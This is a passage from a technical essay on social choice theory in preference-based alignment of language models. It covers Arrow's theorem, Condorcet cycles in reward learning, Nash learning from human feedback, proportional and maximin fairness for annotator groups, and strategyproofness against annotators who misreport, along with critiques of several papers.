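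Three annotators and three responses are enough to produce the conflict. Suppose a rule treats all annotators alike and all responses alike. By IIA, it must then handle every pair that splits two to one in the same way, by siding with the majority, siding with the minority, or declaring a tie. If the rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, either of the first two options produces a cycle, so the rule must declare a tie. Now suppose the rankings are A, B, C; C, A, B; and A, C, B. Annotators split two to one on A and C, and also on B and C, so the rule must tie both pairs. Transitivity then requires a tie between A and B, although all three annotators prefer A to B. Arrow proved that the conflict remains even if the rule may favour some annotators or responses, as long as there is no dictator.

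### What follows for universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can align a model while treating all annotators equally. The theorem doesn't concern uniqueness, though. Many rules, including the Borda count, treat annotators equally, but each violates one of the theorem's other conditions.

These rules can disagree, as they did in the earlier example with 23 voters. In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C; 45% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. Plurality voting picks B and instant runoff picks A. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners.) BT learning ranks B first and A last when every pair is compared equally often. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a released model. This advice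 is sensible, but it rests on disagreements like this one and doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

Three of the theorem's assumptions determine how much it limits a developer. One is that annotators supply only rankings. If they could report how much they value each response on a common scale, ranking responses by their total value would satisfy the corresponding versions of all four conditions without a dictator. Ratings on private scales aren't enough. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds when the rule can't compare one person's units with another's.

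The theorem also requires the rule to handle every profile. Suppose the responses to a prompt range from cautious to blunt, and each annotator has an ideal level of bluntness and likes a response less the further it is from that level in either direction. With an odd number of annotators, majority preferences always form a consistent ranking, so majority rule meets the other conditions on these profiles. The theorem does not establish how often annotators' preferences on real prompts fit this pattern.

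Finally, Arrow's theorem applies to rules that output a ranking, while a language model outputs a probability distribution over responses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a policy that gives the favourite response of a randomly drawn annotator. This policy never produces a response that everyone ranks below another, and it gives no one full control.

Mishra's stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, relies on a different theorem, published by Sen in 1970. Under this theorem, no rule can respect unanimity on every profile of preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would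 rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each man can choose between reading it himself and nobody reading it. The prude's choice rules out the prude reading it, and the libertine's choice rules out nobody reading it. That leaves the libertine reading it, but unanimity rules this out because both men would rather the prude read it.

Mishra adapts this to three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". These rankings don't produce the paradox. "Not fascist" is the second annotator's first choice, so the annotators don't both prefer another statement to it, and selecting it respects the second annotator's right to choose it over "complicated". The paradox appears only if the second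 annotator ranks them "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated".

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that any RLHF model will be misaligned with every user in some respect. It proves only that rights and unanimity conflict on at least one preference profile. The conflict also requires that people care about one another's private choices. If users care only about their own answers, a model can settle private matters separately for each user without violating either condition.

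Mishra suggests building models for narrower groups of users instead. Arrow's theorem also applies within each group, so this helps only to the extent that a group's members have more similar preferences than the population as a whole.

### When a reward exists for a given profile

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every profile. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward can represent one particular profile. By their lenient standard, a reward captures the group's preferences if $r(y) > r(z)$ whenever more than half of the annotators prefer $y$ to $z$. The reward need not reflect the size of any majority.

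They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward, as the earlier three-way example showed. If there is no cycle, we can start with any response and keep moving to one that beats it without ever returning to an earlier response, so we must stop at one that beats all the others. We can then construct the reward by giving that response the highest value, removing it, and repeating the process with the rest.

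A tester looking for cycles only has to check sets of three responses, because any shortest cycle has length three. Suppose a shortest cycle had $k > 3$ responses, with $y_1$ beating $y_2$, $y_2$ beating $y_3$, and so on until $y_k$ beats $y_1$. If $y_k$ beat $y_2$, leaving out $y_1$ would give a shorter cycle, so $y_2$ must beat $y_k$. But then $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_k$ form a cycle of three, which contradicts the assumption that $k > 3$.

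Training may not find a suitable reward even when one exists. In the running example, the majorities are consistent and a reward can capture them, but BT learning puts B first. In Mishra's example, no such reward exists. A beats B with 55%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 70%, so every reward contradicts at least one majority.

### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version, at least three annotators each rank $n$ responses, independently of one another, and every ranking is equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

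$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

With three annotators, a given set of three responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. The proof divides the responses into separate triples, which form cycles independently, so the probability of no cycle is at most $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher because the proof leaves out overlapping triples. OpenAI's contractors ranked at most nine responses for one prompt. Nine responses contain 84 triples, of which 4.7 on average would be cycles.

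The more general version lets some responses be more popular than others. In the Luce model, each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between fixed positive limits, the same kind of bound holds, but its constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

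In these theorems, the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) wrongly describes cycles as becoming certain as the number of annotators grows. With three responses and impartial culture, adding annotators raises the probability of a cycle only from 5.6% towards a limit of about 8.8%. If the responses have different weights, the probability tends to zero as annotators are added. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle one time in 30, and larger groups eventually produce almost none.

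Cycles disappear because, under the Luce model, a random annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is the BT formula with reward $r(i) = \log\lambda_i$. A single reward therefore reproduces every win rate in the population from which the annotators come. The cycles arise because a fixed panel is a small sample, and with very many responses some of its narrow majorities will point the wrong way. Under impartial culture, every pair is tied in the population, and equal rewards represent that perfectly.

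Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a reward model can't accurately capture human preferences. Their theorem establishes this for the majorities of a fixed panel that ranks a very large number of responses, not for the population the panel is drawn from. Cycles persist as annotators are added only if the population contains groups whose rankings conflict in a way that produces them, as in Mishra's example, and neither probability model generates such groups. A developer who finds a cycle in a small panel should recruit more annotators before concluding that no single reward can represent the population's preferences.

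The assumption of bounded weights also matters. It means that each new response has at least a fixed minimum chance of beating the best one, however many responses there already are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses.

### How common cycles are in practice

There is much less evidence from real judgments than there is theory. Liu and colleagues cite a political scientist's 2001 report of a cycle in a large electorate. They also simulate populations by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these populations have a cycle. The report shows that real cycles exist, but neither it nor the simulation measures how often they occur in judgments of language model responses.

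Such a rate needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If a population is evenly divided on every pair and a panel of three ranks each triple, 5.6% of triples will form cycles by chance. If a different annotator judges each pair, 25% will, because two of the eight possible sets of judgments are cycles. In the running example, where the population has no cycle, single labels produced a cycle 24% of the time. A raw count of cycles in a preference dataset is therefore not very informative unless each pair has enough labels to separate the population's disagreements from sampling noise.

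### What a scalar reward costs in lost accuracy

Dong and colleagues measure how far a reward model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones, rather than counting cycles. Reward models commonly use an encoder $\phi$ to convert a prompt and response into a vector, and compute the reward from that vector. If $\phi$ gives two responses the same vector, they receive the same reward.

Write $p$ for the actual win rate on a pair and $p_\phi$ for the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the encoder. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, meaning the reward model's expected logistic loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, splits exactly into two parts:

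$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss arises because the encoder discards some differences between responses, and a better encoder can reduce it to zero. The agreement loss comes from forcing the remaining win rates onto a single scale, so a better encoder can't remove it.

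Their example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with a win rate of 2/3. The responses have the features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. An encoder that keeps only the first feature can't tell the first response from the third. The second response loses to the first two thirds of the time and beats the third two thirds of the time, so the average is one half, and equal rewards fit that perfectly. All the excess loss is then embedding loss. An encoder that keeps both features distinguishes all three responses, but any exact fit would need

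$$\big(r_1-r_2\big)+\big(r_2-r_3\big)+\big(r_3-r_1\big) = 3\log 2,$$

and the left side is always zero. All the excess loss is now agreement cost.

If the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently and uniformly, the excess loss is about 0.038 in both cases. The richer encoder moves the loss from one term to the other without making the best reward model worse.

The paper's main theorem is a lower bound on the total:

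$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; 2e_\phi + \tfrac12\Big(\log\tfrac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\Big)^2 \bar P_\phi^{\delta}.$$

Here $e_\phi$ is the mean squared difference between $p$ and $p_\phi$. The term $\bar P_\phi^{\delta}$ is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least $\delta$, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided majority. For the encoder that keeps both features, $e_\phi$ is zero, and setting $\delta = 1/6$ gives a bound of about 0.012, roughly a third of the actual loss.

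The bound covers only rewards whose predictions, on every pair, are no further from 50% than $p_\phi$. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but ordinary BT fits can violate it. In Mishra's example, 45% of annotators prefer B to A, so the condition limits the prediction to between 45% and 55%, but the BT fit predicts 62%.

Dong and colleagues infer from the opposing trends in the two terms that both the smallest and the largest encoders can be suboptimal. But if rewards are unrestricted and fitted exactly, the largest encoder can't be worse than the smaller ones. Dong and colleagues assume that each richer encoder preserves every distinction the simpler one made, so a reward model built on the richer encoder can reproduce the old rewards, and the best achievable loss never rises. Richer encoders can still do worse in practice, for example by overfitting a small dataset, but that is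 a different problem from conflicting preferences.

They tested the trade-off on synthetic data and on three datasets of human preferences. Jester contains ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of sushi types, and MT-Bench contains judgments of chatbot responses in multi-turn conversations. The researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and represented each item with a pretrained text encoder. As they increased the dimension of the representation, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three human datasets. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

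The researchers computed these losses on the full datasets, so overfitting can't explain a minimum at an intermediate dimension. Exact fitting of nested representations can't produce one either. For the reward models, incomplete optimisation is a possible cause, since the researchers fitted the rewards by gradient descent with shrinking steps. For Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), they held the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses, so they didn't look for the best fit at each dimension.

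A positive agreement cost also doesn't prove that a dataset contains cycles. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majorities are consistent. But BT requires the odds to multiply along the chain, so the first two win rates imply that 69% prefer A to C. This mismatch creates an agreement cost without any cycle. Dong and colleagues don't report how often majorities in the three datasets form cycles, so their experiments show that a BT reward fits real preferences imperfectly, but not that it's impossible for any reward to rank the responses as the majorities do.

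The split is still useful for diagnosis. If most of the excess loss is embedding loss, a developer should improve the encoder. If most of it is agreement cost, the developer needs a different model of preferences or a way to account for who is judging.

### What randomised policies achieve in a cycle

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not require a scalar reward. Without a penalty for deviating from the base policy, it produces a maximal lottery. In Mishra's example, this lottery assigns a probability of 50% to A, 40% to B and 10% to C. Annotators prefer a draw from this lottery to any fixed response exactly half the time, so no other policy can beat it.

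The guarantee holds only on average, so a user may still receive A even though 70% of annotators prefer C to it. Randomising prevents any one majority from always losing, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the majorities.

Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, NLHF settles on a single response exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise its equilibrium is random. A cycle among the responses that the winner beats makes no difference. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with majorities of 51% to 53%, so NLHF always gives the fourth. BT learning also ranks it first, although no reward can represent all the majorities. A cycle is a serious problem for a reward model mainly when it includes the top responses.

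When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium gives probability only to responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. If the Smith set has three members, each gets some probability, but Liu and colleagues give an example with four members in which one gets none.

They present this randomness as a way to preserve minority preferences. They also prove that under the Luce model with bounded weights, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses $n$ grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Like the result on cycles, this one applies when the panel is fixed and the set of responses grows.

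The claim about minorities is weaker than it sounds. If there are only two responses and 51% of annotators prefer A to B, NLHF always produces A and never B, which the other 49% prefer. The policy becomes random only when majority preferences form a cycle, and even then the probabilities don't match the share of annotators who rank each response first. In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank A first and it gets 50% of the probability, while 45% rank B first and it gets 40%.

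Training on a scalar reward can also produce a randomized policy. With a uniform base policy and $\beta = 1$, rewards of $\log 5$, $\log 4$ and 0 for A, B and C produce the same 50%, 40% and 10%. These rewards don't match the annotators' preferences, because they rank A above C when 70% prefer C. So a reward can produce the desired policy even when no reward can represent the majority preferences. But the developer would first have to find the desired probabilities another way, since fitting BT to the comparisons gives different rewards.

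### Changing the payoffs of the game

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to games whose payoff is $\Psi(P(y\succ z))$, where $\Psi$ is a function the developer chooses. Ordinary NLHF uses the win rate $P(y\succ z)$ itself as the payoff. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions on $\Psi$ for Condorcet consistency and for Smith consistency, which requires the policy to use only responses from the Smith set. A broad range of functions meets these conditions, so the two properties don't depend on the exact payoffs.

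The probabilities within the Smith set depend on the payoffs. If the developer sets the payoff to 1 for winning a majority contest, 0 for losing and one half for a tie, the policy in Mishra's example changes from 50%, 40% and 10% to one third each. Both policies satisfy Smith consistency, so that criterion can't be used to choose between them.

The preference model that estimates the win rates must satisfy certain anti-symmetry conditions to ensure Smith consistency, and the paper notes that several models in current use don't guarantee them. The natural requirement is that the estimated chances of $y$ beating $z$ and of $z$ beating $y$ add up to one. A neural network that reads the two responses in order may violate this by favouring whichever comes first.

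Suppose 52.5% of annotators prefer A to B, but the network favors whichever response comes first. It estimates a 60% chance that A beats B when A comes first, and a 55% chance that B beats A when B comes first. If the trained policy's response always comes first, its best strategy in the game is to give A only a third of the time, although A is the Condorcet winner. Converting the second estimate to a 45% chance that A wins and averaging it with the first gives $(0.60 + 0.45)/2 = 0.525$, which makes always giving A the best strategy. This requires running the network twice on each pair.

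The paper also proves that no smooth $\Psi$ achieves exact preference matching. This requirement, from Xiao and colleagues, is that when win rates follow a BT model, the policy's probabilities satisfy $p_i/(p_i+p_j) = P(i\succ j)$ for every pair.

A short argument shows why one payoff function can't do this for prompts with two responses and for prompts with three. Suppose the matching policy is the game's only equilibrium strategy. The policy must then earn the same payoff against every response. Let

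$$h_{ij} = p_i\Big[\Psi\big(\tfrac12\big)-\Psi\Big(\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\Big)\Big].$$

With two responses, equal payoffs require $h_{12}=h_{21}$. With three, they require $h_{12}+h_{13}=h_{12}+h_{23}=h_{13}+h_{23}$, so all three terms must be equal. If the first two responses are equally popular, $h_{12}$ is zero, so the other two terms must also be zero, however popular the third response is. $\Psi$ must therefore be constant. But if every outcome has the same payoff, every policy is an equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that there is only one.

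BT learning achieves preference matching when $\beta = 1$ and the base policy is uniform. Both papers on the game-theoretic approach suggest adding a regularisation term to the game to obtain matching, as researchers have already done for RLHF. They leave the properties of the resulting method to future work.

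## Testing fair shares for groups and incentives to misreport

When there are only two responses, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) always gives the one the majority prefers, however narrow the majority. So does a policy that simply maximises a Bradley-Terry (BT) reward. If 60% of annotators prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, whatever the prompt, neither method ever gives a detailed answer. Even if reward training includes a KL penalty, with $\beta = 10$ and a base policy that produces both styles equally often, the 40% get their preferred style only 1.7% of the time.

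A group that loses on every prompt might ask for a fairer rule, or it might try to win by labelling dishonestly. Social choice theory has axioms for both cases.

### Pooled labels and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early formal account of the problem. They divide the population into groups, each with its own BT model. Pooling the labels averages the groups' win rates. If there are two groups, $u$ and $j$, and $u$ has a share $\eta$ of the population, the pooled win rate $p$ on any pair satisfies

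$$p - p_u = (1-\eta)(p_j - p_u).$$

The pooled data therefore misrepresent a group more if it is small or its preferences are unusual. Since similar linear rewards predict similar win rates, a reward that fits the pooled data must differ from the group's own reward. The main theorem uses this difference to derive a lower bound on how much worse the trained policy is for the group than a policy trained for that group alone. The stated bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. However, the proof sketch squares the difference between the rewards, which would make the bound proportional to $\epsilon^2(1-\eta)^2$.

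Chakraborty and colleagues call this the impossibility of alignment with a single reward. The theorem shows that fitting a reward to pooled labels can't give every group its ideal policy. No single policy could do that if the groups' ideals differ. Using a single reward isn't the real obstacle, because any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward.

The proposed remedy is to maximise the expected reward of whichever group is worst off. The method starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts their labels and refitting the models. Each step of policy training then improves the outcome for the group with the lowest expected reward.

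In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of two to one, accuracy was 73% for the majority but 49% for the minority, no better than guessing. At ten to one, minority accuracy fell to 42%. Policies trained with the maximin method beat the base model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60% judged by the second's. Policies trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data won 55% and 45% of these comparisons.

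Maximin protects small groups, but it doesn't give them proportional shares. If one group prefers concise answers, the other prefers detailed ones, and both care equally about style, the maximin policy without a penalty gives each style half the time, whether the groups split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. Maximin also compares rewards between groups, but pairwise labels don't determine a reward's zero point. Suppose each group's reward is 1 for its preferred style and 0 for the other. Adding 1 to both of the first group's rewards changes none of its preferences, but the second group's expected reward is then never higher than the first's under any policy, so the maximin policy always gives detailed answers.

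### Probability in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, take proportionality itself as the axiom. They define a group as all the annotators who rank the same response first. If $w(y)$ is the share of annotators whose favourite is $y$, population-proportional alignment requires

$$\pi(y) \ge c\,w(y) \quad \text{for every response } y,$$

where $c$ is a positive factor that may depend on the profile. Perfect proportionality means $c = 1$. A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can achieve by lying. However the group changes its rankings, its favourite's probability may not exceed $\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can then make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

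They test these axioms along with probabilistic versions of monotonicity and unanimity. RLHF without a penalty satisfies monotonicity and unanimity but fails both new axioms. NLHF satisfies only unanimity. Random dictatorship, which draws an annotator at random and gives their favourite response, satisfies all four, but a developer can't compute it from win rates alone.

The verdict on RLHF assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, every response that the base policy can produce keeps some probability, so the policy passes the weakest version of proportionality. But in the 60/40 example with $\beta = 10$, the smaller group gets 1.7% instead of 40%, so $c$ is about 0.04. The size of $c$ is therefore more informative than a pass or fail.

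Kim and colleagues' own rule uses each response's worst win rate,

$$u(y) = \min_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

Everyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it to each alternative, so $w(y)$ can't exceed $u(y)$. Every group therefore gets at least $1/\sum_z u(z)$ of its proportional share. In the running example, three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so the worst win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. The policy gives A 60% and B 40%, equal to their shares of first places. C gets nothing because everyone prefers B to it.

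The rule is not always exactly proportional. If half the annotators rank the responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every contest is a tie and the rule gives each response one third, although nobody ranks A first. B and C each get two thirds of their share. No method based on win rates can guarantee more. With $m$ responses, any two can be the first choices of two equal groups with exactly opposite rankings. The win rates are 50% in every such profile, so the method must give the same probabilities in all of them. Some response gets at most $1/m$, and in one of these profiles it is the favourite of half the annotators, so $c$ is at most $2/m$.

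Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which would give A all the probability in the running example. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying each $u(y)$ by $e^{s\,u(y)}$ before normalising. As $s$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response whose lowest pairwise win rate is highest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but at least one group got no probability. With $s = 0$, the new rule won 60% of the time, and every group got at least 49% of its proportional share. In another test, with a small language model and ten colours, standard Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) won 86% of comparisons with the original model but left at least one group with almost nothing. The new method won 62%, and its worst-served group got only 9% of its share.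 The two methods were closer on more realistic prompts. When groups differed in the style they preferred, the worst-served group got 50% of its share under the new method and 38% under DPO.

Whether people should get proportional shares depends on the prompt. If 5% of annotators prefer insulting answers, a proportional policy would insult users one time in twenty. The axiom also counts only first choices. Suppose ten annotators have ten different favourites but all rank the same compromise second. A perfectly proportional policy would never give the compromise, although nine of the ten prefer it to any given favourite. Kim and colleagues' rule gives the compromise 47% of the probability.

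### When a false ranking pays

To prove that RLHF fails their manipulation axiom, Kim and colleagues use a population in which 30% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C; 45% rank them B, A, C; and 25% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score, but B has the highest score if the 45% falsely report B, C, A. The table shows how this false report affects four rules, none of which has a penalty.

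| Rule | Honest reports (A, B, C) | After the lie (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation with BT | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| NLHF | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
| Random dictatorship | 30%, 45%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

The false reports create a Condorcet cycle, so NLHF starts to randomise. Suppose these annotators value B at 1, C at 0 and A at some $v$ in between. They gain under NLHF if $v$ is below 0.8, and under Kim and colleagues' rule if $v$ is below about 0.64. That rule limits the damage but isn't strategyproof. In general, it guarantees that a lying group with share $w$ can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, which is 72.5% here.

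Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that examples like this are unavoidable. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rules that select a single winner from the voters' rankings are dictatorships. Gibbard also proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter or can only choose between two fixed candidates. If the rule must also select any candidate that everyone ranks first, only random dictatorship remains.

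These theorems apply to labelling because a developer cannot check what an annotator really prefers, and a prompt has many more than two possible responses. Most comparisons involve only two responses, and a majority vote on an isolated pair gives nobody a reason to lie. But a reward model generalises, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of responses the annotator wasn't asked about.

### Exaggeration, averages and medians

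Annotators can also gain by overstating how strongly they feel. Suppose the developer estimates how much each of five annotators likes formal language, and the values are 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. The mean is −0.6, so a policy that maximises average reward avoids formality. If the first annotator labels as though their value were 8, the mean rises to 0.6 and the policy becomes formal.

The median is −1 in both cases. The first annotator's value is above the median, so a higher report changes nothing, and a report below −1 would only lower the median. The disadvantage of the median is that it ignores how strongly annotators care. If two annotators had the value 10 and three had −1, the median would still be −1, and the two who care most would lose.

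*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for linear rewards. An annotator's utility is the average reward that the final policy earns under the annotator's own parameter vector. An annotator lies by labelling comparisons according to a different vector. A method is strategyproof if, whatever the others report, honest labelling gives each annotator at least as much expected utility as any lie. It is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if lying never raises an annotator's expected utility by more than $\varepsilon$.

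They show that two earlier methods for diverse annotators, including Chakraborty and colleagues' maximin method, can reward misreporting. In the counterexample, response $a$ has the features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b$ has $(\tfrac34,0)$. The first annotator's vector is $(1,0)$ and the second's is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Both get a utility of $\tfrac12$ from $a$, whereas $b$ gives them $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac38$, so maximin, which maximizes the lowest utility, chooses $a$. If the first annotator instead reports $(1,-1)$, their utility from $a$ appears to be $0$. Maximin then chooses $b$, and their true utility rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$.

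Lying can greatly harm the other annotators. In another example, one annotator invents a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, and the method that maximises total reward switches to a response that is nearly worthless to all the others. The others' preferences in this example are so weak that together they only equal the strongest preference one person may report. The lie would fail if each of them felt as strongly as the liar claims to.

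### The price of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. The example with ten annotators and a compromise shows why. If each annotator values their favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing, the compromise has an average value of 0.99, but a dictator's favourite averages only about 0.1.

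Their proof for randomised methods is too narrow because it treats Gibbard's mixture as containing only dictatorships and rules limited to two responses. A rule that returns a random annotator's first or second choice with equal probability is also strategyproof, and it picks the compromise half the time. The example must be changed so that this rule fails too, for example by giving each annotator two private favourites and moving the compromise to third place.

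To avoid this drawback, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can adjust each feature independently. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate parameter vector to each annotator's labels by maximum likelihood and places a margin of error around it. It then takes the median of each coordinate across annotators and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

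Independence matters because annotators can manipulate a median when features are tied together. Suppose three annotators compare the earlier responses $a$ and $b$, and have the vectors $(1, 0.4)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. Under the median vector, $(0.5, 0.4)$, $a$ beats $b$ by 0.45 to 0.375. The first annotator slightly prefers $b$, and can make it win by reporting $(1, 0)$, which lowers the second median to zero. If the features were independent, this annotator would have no reason to sacrifice the second feature for the first.

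With $d$ features, $k$ annotators and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the guarantees are roughly

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{lost average utility} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and, in the second bound, a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The constant $\kappa$ measures how well an annotator's comparisons cover everything the policy might do. Lying can still pay a little because estimation errors may change a median's sign. The last term is demanding. With 40 annotators and 100 features, it becomes small only when each annotator labels many more than 160,000 comparisons.

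The second guarantee also needs an assumption missing from the proof. According to the proof, the median approaches the mean as more annotators join, for any distribution without heavy tails. This is false for skewed distributions. If 60% of a population has the value −1 and 40% has the value 3, the mean is 0.6 but the median stays at −1 however many annotators there are. The policy then moves the feature in the wrong direction for average utility. The claim holds if preferences are spread symmetrically around their mean, which is unlikely when a majority and a minority hold opposing views.

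### Random dictatorship in a single model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study the choice of a whole model instead of one response. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options and assume that people's utilities are linear in fixed features. For each choice $z$, let $v_z$ be the difference between the options' feature vectors. A model with parameter $\theta$ picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,v_z\rangle)$, and its impact is the vector

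$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[v_z\big(\sigma(\langle\theta,v_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Person $i$'s welfare, compared with choosing by coin toss, is $\langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle$. This is the linear social choice model with impact vectors in place of responses. The impacts that models can achieve or approach form a convex set, so any average of two impacts in the set is also in the set.

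This makes random dictatorship practical. Drawing a person at random and deploying their ideal model is strategyproof, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and in that case they do best by reporting honestly. The expected impact of this lottery is an average of people's ideal impacts, so a single fixed model can match it exactly or as closely as the developer likes. In the 60/40 example, that model gives concise answers 60% of the time.

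Wojtowicz and colleagues also find a larger class of strategyproof rules, including a separate majority vote on each choice. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule these out because each choice has only two options and welfare adds up across choices.

The paper then proves that ordinary RLHF on pooled labels has the same expected impact as asking a random annotator to make each choice. The proof reinterprets the first-order condition for linear rewards. If annotators label without noise and the training choices match those in deployment, pooled RLHF is strategyproof. If each annotator is also equally likely to label any choice, pooled RLHF is equivalent to random dictatorship.

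The apparent conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues arises because they examine methods that maximise reward, whereas in the new result the model picks options at the rates the BT model predicts, as a policy does at $\beta = 1$ with a uniform base policy. A developer who pushes harder towards high rewards loses the guarantee. Pooled RLHF is also "unanimous" in the paper's limited sense that it does what everyone wants when everyone has identical preferences. It can still go against a unanimous preference on one pair when people disagree about others.

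Random dictatorship can greatly reduce welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by fitting linear preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The strategyproof model lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare in all four datasets. Some of the 2,387 people who compared language model responses were worse off than under random choices, whether the model used random dictatorship, used pooled RLHF or maximized average welfare. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removes this harm but lowers the average. These calculations assume that the fitted preferences are true, so they don't measure whether anyone lied.

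### Whether annotators would lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about the final policy and label strategically to change it. They suggest annotators might promote narratives they favour, but offer no evidence that any have.

A hired contractor has little obvious motive to misreport. Contractors are paid the same however the model turns out, and a developer who compares labels with its own researchers' judgments may drop someone whose answers look odd. Anyone can exaggerate a strong view, but ranking a rival response last helps only if the annotator can guess which rival is close to winning. In Kim and colleagues' example, more than 10% of the population has to tell the same lie before B overtakes A on Borda score. In their film data, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF and 1 under NLHF.

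Contractors who rank responses each have far more influence than a voter in a public election. At OpenAI, about 40 people ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, so each handled about 800 prompts on average, or 2.5% of the data. A contractor with strong political views could shift the model's answers on a narrow topic that few others label.

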